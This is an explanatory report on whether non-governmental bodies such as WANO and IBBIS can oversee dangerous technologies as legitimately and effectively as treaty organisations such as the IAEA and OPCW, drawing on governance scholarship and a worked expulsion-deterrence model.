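# Can non-governmental bodies oversee dangerous technologies? Legitimacy and enforcement compared with treaty organisations

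## What is a non-governmental oversight body, and how does it differ from a treaty organisation?

An oversight body sets rules for a risky activity, checks whether people follow them, judges breaches, or does several of these. Governments have often created such bodies by treaty where the risk crosses borders. Companies, scientists and charitable foundations have also founded them without a treaty, sometimes for the same technologies. The operators of the world's nuclear power stations review one another's plants through their own association, and a Swiss foundation supplies software that makers of synthetic DNA can use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

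Whether an oversight body can earn obedience and penalise disobedience depends partly on its legal status. The five arrangements below show the range of legal forms. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the first three, which states created.

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons.
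- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, by inspecting chemical plants and verifying the destruction of old weapons.
- The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons and has no inspectors.
- The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which power companies founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, sends experts from some plants to review others.
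- The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, launched in 2024, develops norms and tools against the misuse of biology, beginning with synthetic DNA.

### The four tasks of oversight

*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010), a study of voluntary codes for multinational firms, divides regulation into rule making, promotion and implementation, monitoring, adjudication and sanctions. This section leaves out promotion and implementation, which is closer to help than to control. The remaining four tasks are setting the rules, gathering evidence by inspection, measurement or records on whether others keep them (verification), judging whether a particular act broke a rule, and making rule-breakers comply or penalising them.

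Few bodies do all four, but the OPCW comes close. States wrote the basic rules into the Convention, and the organisation's technical staff carry out inspections. An Executive Council of 41 member states weighs doubtful cases and can ask a government to correct a problem by a set date. NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a summary by the Indian government's office for the treaty, explains that the conference of all members can then restrict an offender's rights and privileges. Yet under the Convention, which the OPCW publishes, the members cannot expel a state, and the gravest cases go to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. Passing a case to a body with greater power is called referral.

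The nuclear agency depends on referral even more. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the matter to the Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for its materials back, and the members can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote. Wasil and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that the agency has no authority to act directly and simply supplies information. But these measures hurt only a state that wants the agency's help, and decisions on trade sanctions and military force rest with the Security Council.

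Private bodies tend to leave wider gaps in oversight than treaty organisations do. WANO writes performance objectives and its reviewers compare plants with them. Its other programmes cover operating data, support and training, and none of them is a tribunal. IBBIS works on standards and supplies a screening tool, but DNA companies run the tool on their own machines, and IBBIS conceded in a 2026 funding appeal that it has trouble guaranteeing that users will update the software. A treaty does not close these gaps by itself, since the states that made the Biological Weapons Convention set a rule but provided no formal process for verifying compliance.

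### Three kinds of body

| | Treaty organisation | Private body | State-backed private body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | States | Companies, scientists, foundations or campaign groups | Usually the same as for a private body |
| Legal basis | A treaty or other formal agreement between states | A contract among members, or one country's law on associations or foundations | The same, plus a law, a regulator's decision or the practice of courts |
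| Money | Dues on a scale that the members fix together | Members' fees, grants or donations | Fees, or the sale of standards and services |
| Whom it oversees | States, and firms through them | Firms, laboratories or people that agree to take part | Firms and professionals, including some that never agreed |

A body can move into the right-hand column without changing its founders or staff. Brookings' *What Is Private Governance?* describes several ways in which privately written rules gain authority in the United States. The public may simply accept them, as it accepts the safety marks on electrical goods. Courts may use them to decide what counts as good practice. A public agency may enforce them, as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, enforces accounting standards that a private board writes. Legislators may copy them into law or order officials to rely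 on them. A 1996 act, for example, directs federal agencies to use private consensus standards, with some exceptions. Of these routes, only public acceptance does not involve the state. Even a body that relies on it owns property and signs contracts under some country's law, which is why Abbott and Snidal hold that no scheme is entirely private. The two private columns therefore differ in degree, depending on how far a government recognises, supervises or makes compulsory the body's rules or penalties.

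Government funding is a poor guide to whether an oversight body is non-governmental. The World Institute for Nuclear Security, an association under Austrian law that trains and certifies people who guard nuclear material, started with grants from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the American, Norwegian and Canadian governments. Those grants did not oblige any power station to take its advice.

Funding affects how long a body can keep going and whom it is willing to offend. Members of the IAEA and the OPCW owe dues on scales modelled on that of the United Nations, and a state that falls two years behind loses its vote. IBBIS depends on donations. In its 2026 appeal, it sought at least $206,000 for another year's work on its screening tool and warned that without new money the tool would go into maintenance mode that November. Both kinds of body often depend on money from those they oversee.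 Credit-rating agencies take fees from the companies whose securities they rate, a conflict of interest that Brookings links to the financial crisis of 2007. Governments also fund the inspectors who inspect them, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state that owns chemical weapons normally pays for the verification of their destruction. Treaty inspectors are protected because the members set the charges collectively, so a government under suspicion cannot switch to a more lenient inspectorate.

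### What a treaty adds

A treaty binds governments, which control borders, police and criminal law. Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its own citizens anywhere, to do what the treaty forbids. It must also set up a national office to deal with the OPCW. When inspectors visit a privately owned chemical plant, the state is obliged to give them access and must secure the owner's cooperation. The rules therefore apply even to a company that has never heard of the OPCW. A private charter, by contrast, binds only those who sign it. Its founders cannot make binding law, though Abbott and Snidal point out that customers, campaigners and trade associations can press so hard that a voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice.

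Treaty organisations also have a right of entry. Where IAEA safeguards apply, the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to anyone whose job involves the material. The chemical treaty goes further in one respect. If one member suspects another of a breach, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that state, which must admit the team. To prevent practical obstacles from defeating this right, the treaty requires governments to issue inspectors with visas valid for at least two years and to name points of entry from which a team can reach any site within 12 hours. A government may object to an individual inspector only before it receives notice of an inspection. A WANO team, by contrast, can enter a plant because the operator belongs to the association and lets the team in.

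A treaty inspector working inside a country has a legal status that no private charter can confer. Part of that status comes from the organisation's own legal personality, its capacity to hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A private body gets this capacity from one country's law, as IBBIS does from Switzerland's, whereas every member of the IAEA or the OPCW must recognise the organisation's legal capacity on its own territory. Treaty inspectors also have privileges and immunities, which are exemptions from local law that protect their work. During a chemical inspection, the host government may not arrest the inspectors, search their papers or lodgings, or seize their samples, and its courts have no general power to try them. The inspectors must still respect local law, and the head of the OPCW can waive an inspector's immunity where it would obstruct justice. These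 protections matter, for example, when an inspector has found evidence of cheating and is still in the country that cheated. A private investigator in the same position has only the ordinary protection of that country's law, and might face a lawsuit or a police search.

Even so, these powers rest on consent. Under its Statute, the IAEA can inspect projects that it assists and arrangements for which the parties have requested safeguards. Members can also withdraw by written notice. Exit, meaning leaving a body or never joining it in order to escape its rules, is open to states as well as firms.

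### Why dangerous technologies are a hard case

Some standards need little enforcement. Once most manufacturers have settled on one shape of plug, a manufacturer that departs from it loses customers, and the reasons to join grow as others join. Abbott and Snidal contrast such coordination problems with prisoner's dilemmas, in which each firm does best if its rivals restrain themselves and it does not. Safety rules often pose this second, harder problem. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack gives an example from synthetic DNA. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. The incentive to skip screening is real, although Gammack runs a DNA company that screens and would gain from a law that put the same costs on its competitors.

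This problem is worse because a single outsider can do so much damage. A river gets much cleaner when nine in ten factories stop polluting it, but if nine in ten DNA suppliers refuse a dangerous order, the customer can still go to the tenth. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that such a safeguard can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically. The article puts about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers in China, so customers could avoid a purely American rule, private or public, by ordering there.

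Disasters are also too rare for an overseer to learn much from them about its own performance. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima were 25 years apart. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe accident happens once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The roughly 460 reactors whose operators belong to WANO would then have one about every 22 years. If better oversight halved the risk, the average gap would grow to about 43 years, and nobody could tell within a working lifetime whether the improvement came from oversight or luck. Overseers therefore study minor faults and near misses, which helps only if operators report them honestly and if small failures resemble large ones.

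Dual use is a further difficulty, because the same equipment, material or knowledge can serve peaceful and harmful ends. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, describes synthetic DNA and RNA as fundamental to the biotechnology industry but open to accidental or deliberate misuse. An outright ban would lose the benefits, so the Chemical Weapons Convention protects each member's right to make and use toxic chemicals for purposes that the treaty does not prohibit. It sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules with different levels of control. Inspectors must then determine what a plant is for, which is harder than determining what it contains. In biology, national oversight of dual-use research is rare. NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* cites an index in which 94% of countries had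 none.

Openness would make all of this easier, but there are often good reasons for secrecy. Chemical companies have trade secrets, and a public list of the less obvious dangerous DNA sequences could guide an attacker. The Convention lets a state under inspection shield sensitive installations and data that are unrelated to the treaty. World Nuclear Association's *Charter of Ethics*, a statement by the nuclear industry's trade association, treats confidentiality as necessary for candour in voluntary safety reviews. That is plausible, since operators will admit more to colleagues than to the press, but it leaves outsiders largely unable to check the quality of the reviews. Secrecy can also hide accidents. After anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*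 recounts that investigators later found the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant.

### Preventing accidents and stopping weapons

Sverdlovsk was unusual in being an accident inside a weapons programme. Most oversight bodies deal mainly with either accidents or secret weapons programmes, which call for different methods. A power station's operator may be careless or short of money, but it shares the reviewer's aim of preventing a meltdown, so a visiting engineer can learn a great deal by asking. A government that is secretly building a weapon wants the inspector to fail. It will prepare its answers and keep the important building off the list, so the inspector needs measurements, records and rights of access that do not depend on goodwill. DNA screening falls between the two, because the supplier may be willing to cooperate while the customer lies.

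The World Nuclear Association's charter assigns safety standards and the prevention of weapons spread to governments, acting through the IAEA, and the review of plant operations to industry, acting through WANO. Counting each body's successes would therefore favour WANO, because its members mostly want what it offers, while the hardest cases for IAEA inspectors involve governments that are trying to deceive them. A good safety record at WANO would also not show that an industry association could have caught a secret bomb programme. WANO's reviews are more comparable to the IAEA's safety work. Under its Statute, the agency applies its safety standards to its own operations and to projects it assists, and to a country's other nuclear activities only when that country asks.

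## What gives an oversight body the right to be obeyed?

Treaty organisations and private bodies both lack a police force. They can reward compliance or penalise defiance, but these tools take resources and are often unavailable, so both also depend on legitimacy, meaning that the people they affect accept their authority and that this authority is justified. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of the term. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. People might believe that a certifier has this right even though it sells labels without inspecting anything, and a careful inspectorate might have the right even if nobody trusts it.

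### Belief, justification and obedience

Sociologists have mostly studied the belief that an organisation is legitimate. In 1995 Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception or assumption that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some society. Most later research on organisations followed this definition. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter Suchman co-wrote, drops "desirable" because the word confuses legitimacy with status and reputation. It also distinguishes organisations that people take for granted from those that people have examined and found proper. Its example is an old food company that shoppers take for granted but government inspectors check regularly. The company's legitimacy is less secure with the inspectors, even when it passes. An oversight body also has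 several audiences, and the public may take it for granted while the firms it oversees dispute its rules.

Defining legitimacy by perception gives no way to distinguish an honest overseer from a merely persuasive one. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, combines the two senses of the term by defining political legitimacy as a community's acceptance and justification of shared rule. He combines them because arguments for why people should accept a rule often also explain why they do.

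Bernstein takes from the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky the idea that people under a legitimate authority substitute its decisions for their own judgement. Suppose a standards body tells a DNA company to refuse a customer's order that the company's own biologists consider harmless. The company treats the body as an authority if it refuses the order and then argues for changing the rule, but as an adviser if it obeys only when its biologists agree. In Bernstein's view, there is no meaningful governance where members decide each time whether to comply.

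Buchanan and Keohane express much the same idea through what philosophers call a content-independent reason, a reason to follow a rule whatever one thinks of the rule itself. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to keep even a rule that seems pointless. Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard for international institutions than philosophers usually set for states. A legitimate institution may make rules and penalise violations, and others have moral reasons to comply or at least not to interfere. It does not need a right to use force or to shut out rivals. It also does not have to be fully just, since people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress towards it. A private body could never claim the powers of a state, but it might meet this lower standard.

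Self-interest often produces obedience too, but interests shift. A DNA supplier that screens orders to please its customers may stop when a cheaper rival appears, whereas a supplier that regards the rule as binding still has a reason to continue. Buchanan and Keohane therefore expect support based on moral reasons to be more stable.

### Fair procedure and good results

The usual terms for what justifies authority come from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions have input legitimacy ("by the people") when they express the preferences of those who must obey them, through fair procedure and participation. They have output legitimacy ("for the people") when they serve the common interest by solving problems that people cannot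 solve individually, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation. Scharpf also places individual rights, independent courts and the accountability of office holders on the output side, because good results require protection against abuse.

Improving one kind of legitimacy can damage the other. Requiring everyone's agreement gives a rule strong input legitimacy, but members with conflicting interests may then block anything effective. Majority voting gets more done, yet Scharpf argues that a minority has reason to accept defeat only if it belongs to the same community as the majority and can trust the majority to consider its welfare. Such trust is rare among rival states and among competing companies.

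Much of an overseer's work happens between the vote on a rule and the rule's results. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this stage "throughput" and judges it by its efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. An inspectorate with a fair founding vote and a good safety record could still fail on throughput, for example by hiding how it reaches its findings.

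Scharpf was sceptical about how far private associations could govern. He thought their powers over members either depended on voluntary compliance or operated "in the shadow of the state", meaning that the association could fall back on public law and its enforcement. Black gives the state a less central place in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, where regulation often has many centres and the state may be one of several or play no part. This creates coordination problems, because there may be no single body responsible for interpreting the rules. It also leaves people arguing about who should take part, which goals to pursue and which rules count as law.

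The Equator Principles are a loose arrangement under which many banks set sustainable development conditions for borrowers who want to build dams, pipelines and other large projects. When Black wrote in 2008, no organisation was responsible for issuing, interpreting or revising the principles, so anyone who disputed a bank's reading of them had no central body to approach. Black regards non-state regulators that work across borders as the "hard case" for legitimacy. They have no legal mandate, and no court, legislative committee, auditor or ombudsman clearly oversees them. She adds that regulators try to influence what others expect of them, so a body's good reputation may partly reflect its own publicity.

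### Why private bodies face stricter demands

Bernstein argues that what a body must do to gain legitimacy depends on the community whose acceptance it needs and the norms that already prevail in its field. He illustrates this by comparing a treaty with a group of private schemes, both concerned with environmental harm.

The Kyoto Protocol, which came into force in 2005, limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States had refused to ratify it, and it was uncertain whether many other countries would meet their targets. Yet in 25 interviews with people from governments, campaign groups and UN offices, Bernstein found little doubt about its legitimacy. Even an American official said only that the United States could legitimately stay out. Most delegates considered the Protocol legitimate because states had consented to it under international law. They tolerated poor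 results in the short run, although delegates from developing countries and campaign groups warned that lasting failure would destroy support.

State consent did not make every procedure acceptable. Many governments called the 2009 Copenhagen Accord illegitimate because they saw it as a backroom deal, largely between the United States and China. The interviews are also limited evidence of what the wider public thought, since people who spend their careers at climate negotiations probably believe in them more than most people do. Bernstein treats interview evidence as indicative rather than conclusive.

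His private case is the ISEAL Alliance, an umbrella organisation for schemes that certify goods such as timber, fish and coffee. Producers that pass an independent audit can use a scheme's label. Companies, campaigners and local communities typically have seats in the schemes' governing systems, while governments do not. The schemes have had to work hard to show that they are open and representative. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal rights in decisions. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fish, attracted limited support from environmental and social groups, partly because the consumer-goods company Unilever had dominated its development. It overhauled its governance after complaints about a "democratic deficit".

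Bernstein's puzzle is why voluntary schemes for companies had to offer outsiders far more say than the Kyoto Protocol did, despite having a much narrower reach. The protocol affected whole economies, yet most participants accepted that campaign groups could inform and lobby governments but not share their authority.

Part of his explanation is that a treaty organisation inherits authority from states that people already regard as legitimate, while a private scheme has to build its own. The private schemes also grew up after the Cold War, when governments and campaigners were increasingly calling for public participation in global decisions, especially on the environment. The World Trade Organization then asked standard setters, through guidelines, to be transparent and let interested parties comment. A scheme that ignored the guidelines risked a trade dispute.

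The private schemes' audiences also disagreed. Businesses wanted efficiency and commercial advantage, campaigners wanted real improvement in forests and factories, and many people in poorer countries suspected that the schemes served the interests of richer ones. Businesses and campaigners agreed most on the demand for wide participation. In a 2007 ISEAL survey, people involved in certification ranked fair representation in writing standards as the most important source of credibility, followed by independent auditing. Bernstein infers that an industry regulating itself on social or environmental matters would find legitimacy even harder to obtain, because it would face the same demands while including fewer of the affected groups.

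Companies may join a private scheme without accepting its authority in Bernstein's sense. He cites research on forest companies in five countries, most of which judged the Forest Stewardship Council by whether it could protect them from boycotts, improve their reputations or open a niche market. Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?*, suggest that this could change over three phases, as members' support comes to depend less on calculations of costs and benefits and more on a sense that the shared rules are appropriate. On this view, the forest companies were still near the start. The three phases are a proposal for later research to test, and they provide little reassurance where a single early defection could be catastrophic.

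The strict democratic demands may also have been partly a product of their time. Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, argues that the first private schemes had to stress their democratic credentials because they were new. Later schemes could put more weight on performance because people were used to private regulation by then. Private bodies also needed less democratic justification where governments had already agreed on the goal. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private set of rules for measuring emissions, relied mainly on its founders' expertise, since the Kyoto negotiations had settled why emissions should fall.

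Dingwerth places WANO, the nuclear operators' association, in the same group. States regulate nuclear plants closely and people often treat reactor safety as a technical matter, so the association justifies itself almost entirely by its expertise. However, his evidence mostly concerns how organisations present themselves, which need not match what their audiences think. Some newer schemes, including those for palm oil and soy, had trouble representing everyone with a stake, and may have talked less about democracy for that reason.

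Read together, Bernstein and Dingwerth suggest that a private overseer of a dangerous technology will face the lightest demands for legitimacy where states have already set the goals and supervise the operators, and the heaviest where it is filling a gap in public law. A technical reputation may not last. Bernstein notes that small expert communities tend to judge a regulator by its performance, but that legitimacy becomes more complicated when its rules affect wider values such as health. A reactor accident or an escaped pathogen would quickly increase the number of people judging the regulator.

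### Can only states authorise an overseer?

A critic might say that private bodies lack the right to be obeyed however open and expert they become. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An oversight body has a right to be obeyed only if the people it affects, or someone entitled to act for them, have authorised it.
2. Only states are entitled to act for whole populations.
3. States give their authorisation by agreeing to a treaty, whereas private founders can speak only for themselves.
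4. A treaty organisation can therefore have the right to be obeyed, but a private body cannot unless states grant it.

Buchanan and Keohane reject a view closely related to this argument, that global institutions are legitimate if and only if states created them by consent. Their objections bear on all three of the argument's premises.

The idea that states act for whole populations fits democracies much better than dictatorships. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy of its own, and so has none to pass on to a treaty organisation. They also argue that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto, even if treating all states alike protects weak countries from strong ones. Weak states are also in the majority in multilateral institutions, and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those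 institutions.

Counting only democracies would only partly support the premise, because voters have very little influence over what a treaty organisation's inspectors decide. Voters choose a parliament, a government appoints diplomats, the diplomats help to choose the organisation's leaders, and those leaders direct its staff. Private bodies are open to a similar objection, but it still weakens the claim that treaties have a democratic authority that nothing else can match.

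Unequal power weakens the premise that a state authorises a treaty body's actions by signing the treaty. Consent normally has to be voluntary to count, and a weak state may sign because staying out would be ruinous. Buchanan and Keohane give membership of the World Trade Organization as an example. Inequality continues after signature. The World Bank has traditionally answered to its largest donors, and the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s enforced its lending standards less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. In weapons oversight, the IAEA and the OPCW can refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself or a friendly state.

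The remaining premise is that those affected, or their representatives, must have authorised the body. Fallout and disease cross borders, so some of the people at risk live in countries that never joined the relevant treaty. Democratic governments do not reliably represent these people, because they answer to their own voters and tend to neglect foreigners. No world parliament exists to represent them either, and Buchanan and Keohane see no prospect of one. If everyone affected had to authorise a body, none would have the right to oversee these technologies, which is a good reason to doubt the premise.

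Private founders, such as a few companies or a foundation, will usually have consulted even fewer of the people at risk than states have. They might answer that their body governs only its members, who agreed to join, and Bernstein does point out that a body has to justify only as much authority as it claims. Members' consent can justify imposing strict rules on them, but it cannot justify exposing other people to the risks of lenient ones. The founders' defence therefore works for a chess club, whose bad rules affect only its members. It works less well for an association of laboratories with a weak rule on containing pathogens, which endangers people living nearby even if every member accepts it.

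The argument for states therefore establishes only a presumption. Buchanan and Keohane keep part of it by presuming that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. They add three tests. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all human rights violations. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed. Its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and goals.

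Their example of a failure to follow declared procedures comes from the United Nations, so being founded by treaty does not guarantee that a body will behave well. The Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods while under sanctions, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The most serious charge was that UN bodies had not followed their own accountability procedures.

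Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that states had created, so applying their standard to private bodies extends it beyond its original purpose. The extension is plausible, because Keohane later gave a lecture adapting the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. A private body could pass the tests of justice, benefit and good conduct. Without the support of democratic governments, though, it would start with a presumption against it and need unusually good evidence on everything else.

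### Results, expertise and rare disasters

Defenders of private oversight can point to results. If an industry's own inspectors prevent accidents that nobody else could prevent, people have a reason to heed them, whoever appointed them. An engineer who has run a reactor may notice a fault that a diplomat or a lawyer would miss. But while expertise can help an overseer estimate the chance of a leak, it cannot settle how much danger a town should accept in return for cheaper electricity.

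Results are also very hard to demonstrate when the harm is a rare catastrophe. At the illustrative accident rate used earlier, the chance of 20 years without a severe reactor accident anywhere would be about 40%, or about 63% if better oversight halved the risk. Two accident-free decades are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the better overseer, which is weak evidence that oversight has improved. A clean record is not yet enough reason to trust a body that bases its authority on it.

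Buchanan and Keohane suggest using openness as a substitute for evidence that outsiders cannot obtain. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an institution works well, but they can easily tell whether it withholds the information they need to find out. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that persistently refuses to share this information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic examine the car, in which case the buyer can reasonably assume the worst.

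Publishing documents is only part of the remedy. Independent groups must also check the information and explain it to others, and their interests should not align too closely with the institution's. Such groups can restrain officials even when each knows only a little, because officials cannot predict when someone will combine what the groups know.

This substitute is less reliable for dangerous technologies, because an honest overseer may have to keep some things secret. Buchanan and Keohane favour a strong presumption of openness that good reasons can overcome. The need to hide a list of hazardous DNA sequences is one such reason, but it does not justify hiding how well the overseer performs. A body that supervises DNA suppliers could place disguised test orders and publish the share that the suppliers caught, without revealing the sequences. That would show whether routine screening works,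 but not how suppliers would fare against an attacker more inventive than the testers.

### Five questions for judging a body

Bernstein warns against fixing a checklist of legitimacy requirements in advance, because expectations differ between communities and change over time. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of their three tests, and meets them more fully. The questions below are likewise a guide to what to examine, and a bad answer to one need not be decisive.

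- Who consented? Consent counts for more if members renew it, if they could realistically have refused, and if the people who gave it answer to voters or to a wider membership.
- Who is affected? This includes the people whom a weak rule would endanger as well as the firms that must obey it. A body has a stronger claim if both had a say.
- Who pays? A body that depends on one government, donor or group of firms has a reason to avoid findings that would offend them.
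- Who can appeal? A firm may want to challenge a penalty, but neighbours, workers and foreign governments also need a way to challenge a decision that is too lenient.
- What is published? Outsiders need the body's procedures, the reasons for its important decisions, and enough evidence of its performance to test what it says about itself.

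## How can a body without state power punish a rule-breaker?

An oversight body needs penalties because some firms never accept its authority, and those that do may still break a rule when money is short. A private body cannot jail anyone or close a laboratory, so its penalties nearly always depend on fellow members, customers, insurers, journalists or officials.

Penalties usually come late in enforcement. Scott's *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation* studies rules that private bodies apply across borders. It adapts the "enforcement pyramid" that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite designed for public regulators. A regulator begins at the base with education and advice. If these fail, it moves up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to revoking the firm's licence. Most cases can end near the base because the firm knows that harsher penalties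 could follow. In Scott's version for private rules, the steps above warnings are contract penalties, action by a public authority and expulsion.

The right response also depends on why a firm broke the rule. Some firms want to comply and break the rule by accident, so a reminder is enough. "Amoral calculators" comply only when it is profitable, and need a credible threat. Others lack the competence to comply, and a threat does not make them competent. This last group may be large. Hund and Elkhamri (2005), in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Means To Promote Nonproliferation*, cite a survey of 120 leading American exporters of weapons and dual-use goods. Nearly 54% had reported their own violations, and more than 81% of respondents named ignorance of the export rules as an important cause. The survey may overstate ignorance, because firms would rather admit to it than to greed, but some of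 them probably did need training more than punishment.

### The available penalties

Expulsion is the penalty a membership body controls most directly. It works only if the other members support it and outsiders treat the expelled firm differently afterwards. In some industries a firm can hardly trade without belonging to a credible scheme, and Scott expects members there to give way well before expulsion. Elsewhere the body needs its members more than they need it, so it treats them gently. Expulsion also leaves the offender outside the rules, and it may have inside knowledge it can use to disrupt the scheme. This is a serious drawback for dangerous technologies, because expelling a laboratory that mishandles pathogens ends the association's inspections without making the laboratory safer.

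Contract penalties allow smaller steps. An association can write fines into its membership agreement, and a buyer can write a private standard into its contract with a supplier. If the supplier breaks the standard, the buyer may reject goods, withhold payment or require the supplier to change its procedures. But someone has to want to claim the penalty, and a court or arbitrator may have to back the claim. Scott cites research on commercial disputes in which the parties often settled without consulting the contract or their lawyers. This keeps a business relationship going, but it could also mean that a buyer in a hurry overlooks a safety breach.

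Withdrawing a firm's certificate hurts it only if enough customers care about the certificate to buy elsewhere. The certifier must also find the breach and be willing to lose a paying client. Even then, the firm may be able to switch to a less strict scheme, as timber companies could after producers set up rivals to the Forest Stewardship Council.

Insurers can refuse to cover a firm that ignores a safety standard, or charge it more. This is a powerful penalty where the law or a lender requires insurance. It fails if another insurer will cover the firm, if the firm can operate without insurance, or if disasters are too rare for insurers to price the risk. American nuclear plant owners insure one another, which makes it somewhat harder for an unsafe operator to switch insurers and gives each owner a stake in the others' safety.

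Publishing a breach takes few resources, but it works only if readers care and can act on what they learn. Scott suggests that bad publicity worries firms with valuable brands more than a small fine does. A component maker unknown to the public has less to lose. Publication can also work within a small trade. When a diamond dealer is slow to obey an arbitration ruling, the world's diamond exchanges may display the ruling and the dealer's photograph in their trading rooms, where potential trading partners can see them. Safety bodies that promise confidentiality usually cannot use this penalty.

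Peer pressure is strongest when the public blames a whole industry for one firm's accident. Hund and Elkhamri cite the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, India, after which chemical companies set up a joint safety programme. The pressure may be as mild as an awkward question from another company's chief executive. It works only if firms can see what their peers are doing and are willing to criticise it, and they are unlikely to criticise a lax practice that they all profit from. If they go further and jointly refuse to deal with an offender, they may break competition law.

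Finally, a private body can refer an offender to a government. Scott ranks this step below expulsion, because a regulator can penalise a firm while the firm remains a member and still has to follow the private rules. Officials can act only if they have a law to apply and are willing to apply it. European consumer law, for example, forbids a firm to present itself as a member of a self-regulatory scheme if it does not belong, or if it belongs but does not routinely comply. This law does not cover firms that made no such claim. If the offender is a government, the private body has to refer the case to other governments, which may face a veto in the Security Council.

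These penalties can reinforce one another. A regulator might obtain a mild formal undertaking from a firm, newspapers might report it, and the firm's business partners might then reconsider their contracts. The total harm to the firm could be much greater than anything the regulator imposed.

### When is the threat of expulsion enough?

The following model is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers. Suppose membership of a body is worth M a year to a firm, perhaps because some customers buy only from members, and following the rules costs the firm c a year. If the firm cheats, the body catches it with probability p and expels it permanently. The firm discounts the future at a rate r, so an income of 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 1/r today.

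The firm joins if M is at least c. Once inside, it can save c by cheating for a year. If the body catches it, the firm loses the net benefit of membership, M − c, in every later year, and that stream is worth (M − c)/r today. The firm therefore complies if

p(M − c)/r ≥ c

The table applies this condition with r = 0.1. The money amounts could be in thousands of dollars.

| Value of membership, M | Chance of detection, p | Cost of the rule, and saving from cheating, c | Expected loss from cheating, p(M − c)/r | Result |
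|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 20 | 25 | Complies |
| 30 | 0.25 | 25 | 12.5 | Cheats |
| 35 | 0.25 | 25 | 25 | Just complies |
| 30 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | Just complies |

If a stricter rule raises the cost of compliance from 20 to 25, the temptation to cheat rises by a quarter and the expected penalty halves. The penalty shrinks because an expelled firm no longer pays to comply, which saves it more when the rule is stricter. A stricter rule therefore weakens the threat of expulsion unless membership becomes more valuable or detection improves. In this example, either raising M to 35 or doubling the chance of detection is just enough to restore compliance.

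Rearranging the condition gives the most expensive rule the body can enforce, c = pM/(p + r). With M at 30 and p at 0.25, this is about 21.4. The limit is the same for a firm that plans to cheat every year until the body catches it. A firm would join under any rule that costs up to 30, so a rule that costs between 21.4 and 30 attracts members that intend to cheat. A long membership list is then poor evidence that anyone is complying.

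A fine does not escape this limit if the firm can resign instead of paying. In the second row of the table, remaining a member is worth 5 a year, or 50 in total, so the firm would leave rather than pay a fine of more than 50. The threat of a fine is then no stronger than the threat of expulsion. A deposit would help, because the firm could not take it back by leaving. If the body expelled a cheat and also kept a deposit of 50, the expected loss would rise from 12.5 to 25, again just enough. (This assumes that an honest firm receives the interest on its deposit.)

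### Outsiders, invisible safety and very large harms

Some firms never join because M is less than c for them, so the threat of expulsion has no effect on them. They may still be free riders, because if the members' precautions prevent accidents, the whole industry keeps its good reputation. Hund and Elkhamri describe an environmental programme whose 16 members produced two-thirds of the world's cement outside China. That is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but in a market such as synthetic DNA, the same coverage would leave plenty of willing sellers outside the scheme.

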